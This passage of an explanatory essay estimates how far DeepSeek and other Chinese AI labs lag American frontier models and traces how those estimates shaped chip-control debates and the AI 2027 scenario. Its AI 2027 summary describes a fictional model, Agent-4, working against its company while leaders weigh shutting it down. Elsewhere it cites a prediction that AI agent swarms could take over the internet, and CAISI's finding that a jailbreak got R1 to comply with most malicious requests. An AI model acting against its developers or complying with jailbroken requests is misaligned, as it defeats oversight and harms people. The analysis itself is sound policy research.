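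The figure makes more sense as a forward-looking lag, meaning the time DeepSeek would need to reach the frontier's current level. DeepSeek gained 9.5 ECI points in the fifteen months between R1 and the V4 Pro preview, or about 7.6 a year, little more than half the frontier's pace. GPT-5.5 was 9.4 points ahead of the preview. At DeepSeek's earlier pace, reaching GPT-5.5's score would have taken about fifteen months, which is in the middle of the reported range.

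DeepSeek then moved faster, closing six points of the 9.4-point gap in under four months with the August update of V4 Pro. On this scale, at least, a forecast that DeepSeek would need 12 to 18 months to match GPT-5.5 looks too long.

### Compute and unreleased models

A shortage of compute could still slow DeepSeek down in ways that its current scores don't show. A lag estimated from those scores reflects models that DeepSeek has already trained. More capable models may require larger training runs and more experiments, and the company also needs compute to serve its customers.

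As a hypothetical example, if DeepSeek doubled its compute every year and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, its effective compute would grow sixfold a year. At that rate, it would take about 20 months to make up a twentyfold shortage.

The true delay could be much shorter. A twentyfold difference in total compute doesn't mean that each American model took twenty times as much compute to train. DeepSeek can also copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models (distillation). V4 Pro matched an eight-month-old American model, which suggests that such advantages have offset much of the shortage so far.

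Most estimates leave out the models that American labs have but haven't released. Counting each American model from its first internal use would lengthen the backward-looking lag by however long the lab held the model back. Including unreleased models would lengthen the forward-looking lag by however long DeepSeek needs to get from the level of the best released American model to that of the best unreleased one. DeepSeek may have unreleased models too, and counting them would shorten both lags.

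Mythos Preview is the clearest case. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic gave access only to selected cyber defenders. In CAISI's July results, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench against 41% for GPT-5.5, and 90% against 81% on SWE-Bench Verified. The two were about level on PortBench, and GPT-5.5 did better on CTF-Archive. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, so leaving out the unreleased model hid a large American lead in writing exploits and a smaller one in fixing software, but little elsewhere.

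Even in building exploits, a Chinese lab took less than a year to follow Anthropic. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own. They did not find that the two models were equally good at this, and GLM-5.3 is not a DeepSeek model.

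## How the estimates entered forecasts and policy

In late January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* for stricter limits on selling AI chips to China. He wrote that DeepSeek had nearly matched the performance of American models seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money.

Amodei was describing V3, which DeepSeek had released a month earlier and then trained further to make R1. His figure is based on training dates. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before the essay, and DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024. He added that Sonnet was still notably ahead in many tests, so by his account V3 lagged by more than the seven to ten months between the two models' training. However, Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and chose his own company's model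 for the comparison.

R1 looked much closer to the frontier. Amodei thought its results were similar to those of OpenAI's o1, which had appeared in preview only four months earlier. He attributed this to the newness of the method. Labs had just begun to train models to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers, and spending $1 million instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains. Several companies could keep up for a while, but he expected this to end quickly as spending rose. He was partly right, since DeepSeek's lag on Epoch's scale grew during 2025 but then levelled off at about six months.

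### From a lag to a case for chip controls

Amodei first argued that DeepSeek's low costs were normal. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also weaker than the best American models, a gap he equated to a twofold difference in cost. A model that cost one-eighth as much to train as American models from a year earlier (4 × 2 = 8) would therefore have been on trend.

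He also did not expect cheaper training to reduce demand for chips, because labs spend the savings on more capable models. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips. If Chinese companies had them too, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more of it to military use. If Chinese companies lacked the chips, only the US and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time, and they could use it to build better AI and extend their lead.

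The case for controls rests on how many chips future models will need. The lag of seven to ten months helps show that DeepSeek had followed the usual cost trend, but a lag of three months or fifteen would not change the case for controls. A way to reach the frontier with few chips would undermine it.

A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objected that China could steal the first such models almost immediately, but conceded that it might still lack the computing power to run them on a competitive scale.

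### Had the controls failed?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew the opposite conclusion from R1. It argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because Chinese engineers were learning to do more with limited computing power. It also warned that overly broad controls would cost American companies sales while doing little for US leadership in AI.

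Amodei replied that DeepSeek had not been short of chips. It reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had. He wrote that the export controls were never meant to stop purchases of that size, and that smugglers who can hide $1 billion of trade would struggle to hide $100 billion.

The reported mix of chips partly supports him. It included H100s, which the US had always banned, but also H20s, which were still legal, and H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls of October 2022. Gregory Allen testified to Congress that former officials told him they knew by December 2022 that sales of the H800 and the similar A800 would defeat the policy. The government did not ban the two chips until October 2023. In the twelve months between the first controls and that ban, Nvidia disclosed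 more than $9 billion in sales to China.

R1 doesn't show whether strict controls would have worked, because DeepSeek could have bought many of its chips legally. Amodei expected the difference in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of data centers. If the leaked account of Liang Wenfeng's investor meeting is accurate, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of the American labs' computing power by May 2026. By most measures, its lag that month was still well under a year.

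### What other lab leaders have said

Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, also played down DeepSeek's efficiency at first. Fortune (2025) quoted him in February 2025 as saying DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve" and seemed to have distilled some Western models, though he gave no specifics.

In January 2026 Hassabis told a CNBC podcast that Chinese models were perhaps only "a matter of months" behind, according to Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models*. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported him as suggesting in the same interview that China would close the gap within months. These claims differ, because a model that is six months behind today could still be six months behind next year. TechCentral.ie credits the progress to Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), so the remark is better evidence about China's lag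 than about DeepSeek's.

Chinese lab leaders were more pessimistic that month at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates much of the discussion. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said the gap might still be widening. He said success with open models gave a flattering picture because most American models remained closed. Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in three to five years at 20%, and called even that very optimistic. He estimated the US had ten to a hundred times as much computing power. He said American labs used much of theirs for research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers.

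Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought a Chinese lead was quite likely. He believed Chinese teams could quickly reproduce anything others had shown to be possible, but that too few took risks on unproven ideas. That would explain how a lag could stay short for years without closing.

Lin also gave the Brookings argument some support. He said scarce chips force engineers to design algorithms and hardware systems together, which richer labs have little reason to do. He still expected the shortage to hold China back overall. DeepSeek did not attend. Everyone on the panel had something to gain from more investment in Chinese AI, and the moderator called for more at the end.

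### The two-month lag in *AI 2027*

Forecasters need to estimate the lag because it affects how the leading country behaves. The best-known forecast that does this is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), a month-by-month scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. Its leading American and Chinese companies are the fictional OpenBrain and DeepCent.

In the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its government begins to merge the country's AI research into one project. In February 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2, an unreleased OpenBrain model, which helps cut DeepCent's lag to two months by August.

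Six months was a good guess for the lag in mid-2026, close to Epoch's figure for V4 Pro and a little below CAISI's. But the rest of the plot follows from a two-month lag, which is measured from unreleased models and depends on a successful theft, so it can't be confirmed or refuted using the published estimates for DeepSeek.

By August 2027, those two months also represent about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress, because AI systems do most of the research and OpenBrain's algorithms improve 25 times as fast as they would with human researchers alone. DeepCent's speedup over human researchers is only 10 times, but so was OpenBrain's in June. DeepCent is following the same path at the same speed two months later, so its lag stays constant even as the difference in capability widens.

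In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the company's newest model, Agent-4, is working against it, and asks to shut the model down until they understand more. Company leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is "just two months behind". The same argument comes up again in October before a committee of company and government representatives. The scenario then splits into two endings, in which the committee either carries on or votes 6–4 to slow down.

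In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a model that is easier to monitor but much less capable, and loses its lead by December. It regains the lead only because the US president has forced its American rivals to sell it most of their computing power, which gives it five times as much as DeepCent.

In July 2025 the AI 2027 team pushed back its median forecast for a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers at lower cost, by a year and a half. In November 2025 the team stressed that 2027 had been its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that its medians had been somewhat later. A later date would give the lag more time to grow or shrink before the scenario's decision to slow down arises.

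### How much of a lead can a leader spend?

Amodei argued for a long US lead on safety grounds in an interview with ChinaTalk soon after his essay. If the US and China are level, he said, neither has much reason to slow down, and opponents of safety laws can fairly argue that the laws would let China jump ahead. If the US is two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months making sure its systems are safe and still be in front. He favored export controls partly because they lengthen the lead without requiring American labs to hurry.

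The limit on such a pause is the follower's forward-looking lag:

longest pause = backward-looking lag × (leader's past pace ÷ follower's pace)

The leader's past pace here is its average speed over the stretch that the follower still has to cover.

| Follower's pace | Three-month lag | Twelve-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Half the leader's | 6 months | 24 months |
| Equal to the leader's | 3 months | 12 months |
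| One and a half times the leader's | 2 months | 8 months |

These pauses use up the whole lead. Amodei proposed using a quarter of it. If both sides advanced at the same pace, that would allow three months from a twelve-month lead but only about three weeks from a three-month lead.

The slowdown ending gives a rough idea of how much time safety work might take. OpenBrain needs about three months, from October to January, to produce a model that its researchers can understand and trust. That would use up all of a three-month lead and leave nine months of a twelve-month lead. AI systems do most of that research in the scenario, so a lab that relied more on people would probably need longer.

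The formula treats the follower's pace as independent of what the leader does. If Chinese labs keep up partly by distilling American models, a pause in American releases would slow them too, and the lead would last longer than the figures in the table. Theft would make the lead shorter than those figures.

The relevant lag also depends on who is acting. For the US as a whole, it is the lag of the closest Chinese lab, which is often not DeepSeek. For an American company acting alone, it may be the lag of another American company, and *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's rivals only three to nine months behind. Amodei pointed out that a law could bind all the American labs, but that nothing comparable binds the US and China.

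An agreement between the two countries would remove the limit, because neither would have to use up its lead. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from July 2026 for a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade.

### Chip controls and distillation

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. CAISI's results were soon cited in the debate over controls. In May 2026, Anthropic argued in *2028* (2026) that a close race with less careful labs would be dangerous, citing CAISI's tests of a common jailbreaking technique. With it, R1's May 2025 update went along with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models that CAISI tested for comparison did so for only 8%.

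Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in December, told senators that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

Anthropic's May paper put American models "at least several months ahead". It called the controls incredibly successful and said that Chinese labs had stayed close through talent, loopholes in the controls and large-scale distillation. Anthropic wrote that the US might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it dealt with the loopholes and the distillation.

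The two ends of that range imply very different rates of Chinese progress. If Chinese labs start seven months behind, they would be twelve months behind two years later if they made 19 months of American progress in 24 months, or about 80% of the American pace. That is plausible, since DeepSeek managed little more than half the frontier's pace between R1 and the V4 preview. To fall 24 months behind, they would have to make only seven months of progress in those two years, less than 30% of the American pace.

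Anthropic's explanation is also hard to test with the lag alone, because it fits both a long lag, which would suggest that the controls work, and a short one, which would suggest that Chinese labs are getting around them. Testing it would take good data on how many restricted chips those labs obtain and how much they gain from distillation.

Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic wanted tighter controls in July 2026 on the grounds that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation. So Anthropic has used both the American lead and its erosion as reasons to tighten controls.

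Opponents of the controls can also start from either position. Brookings took DeepSeek's near-parity in 2025 as a sign that controls were backfiring. As ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider put it to Amodei, Nvidia starts from an American lead in chips and argues that Huawei gains more customers when the US sells fewer chips to China. Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but thought this would be too late to matter because he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when powerful AI will arrive, and a later arrival would strengthen Nvidia's argument.

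Distillation became a separate dispute in 2026. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) notes that the practice is fairly common in the industry, but the Trump administration regards large-scale Chinese distillation as "adversarial" and has threatened sanctions. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and accused the US of seeking a monopoly.

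A few days after the agencies' warning, Amodei published another essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China. In early 2025 he had thought the evidence of danger was far too weak to make two superpowers pause. In the new essay, he predicted that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, and wrote that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation.

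President Trump responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that the US was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He cited the lead to play down the need to slow at all, whereas Amodei had treated it as something the US could partly give up for safety. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article carried by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, attacked Amodei's essay and attributed his proposals to worries about competition.

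Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that, from Beijing's perspective, it is unclear what cooperation on safety would look like while the US restricts China's access to the most advanced computing power.
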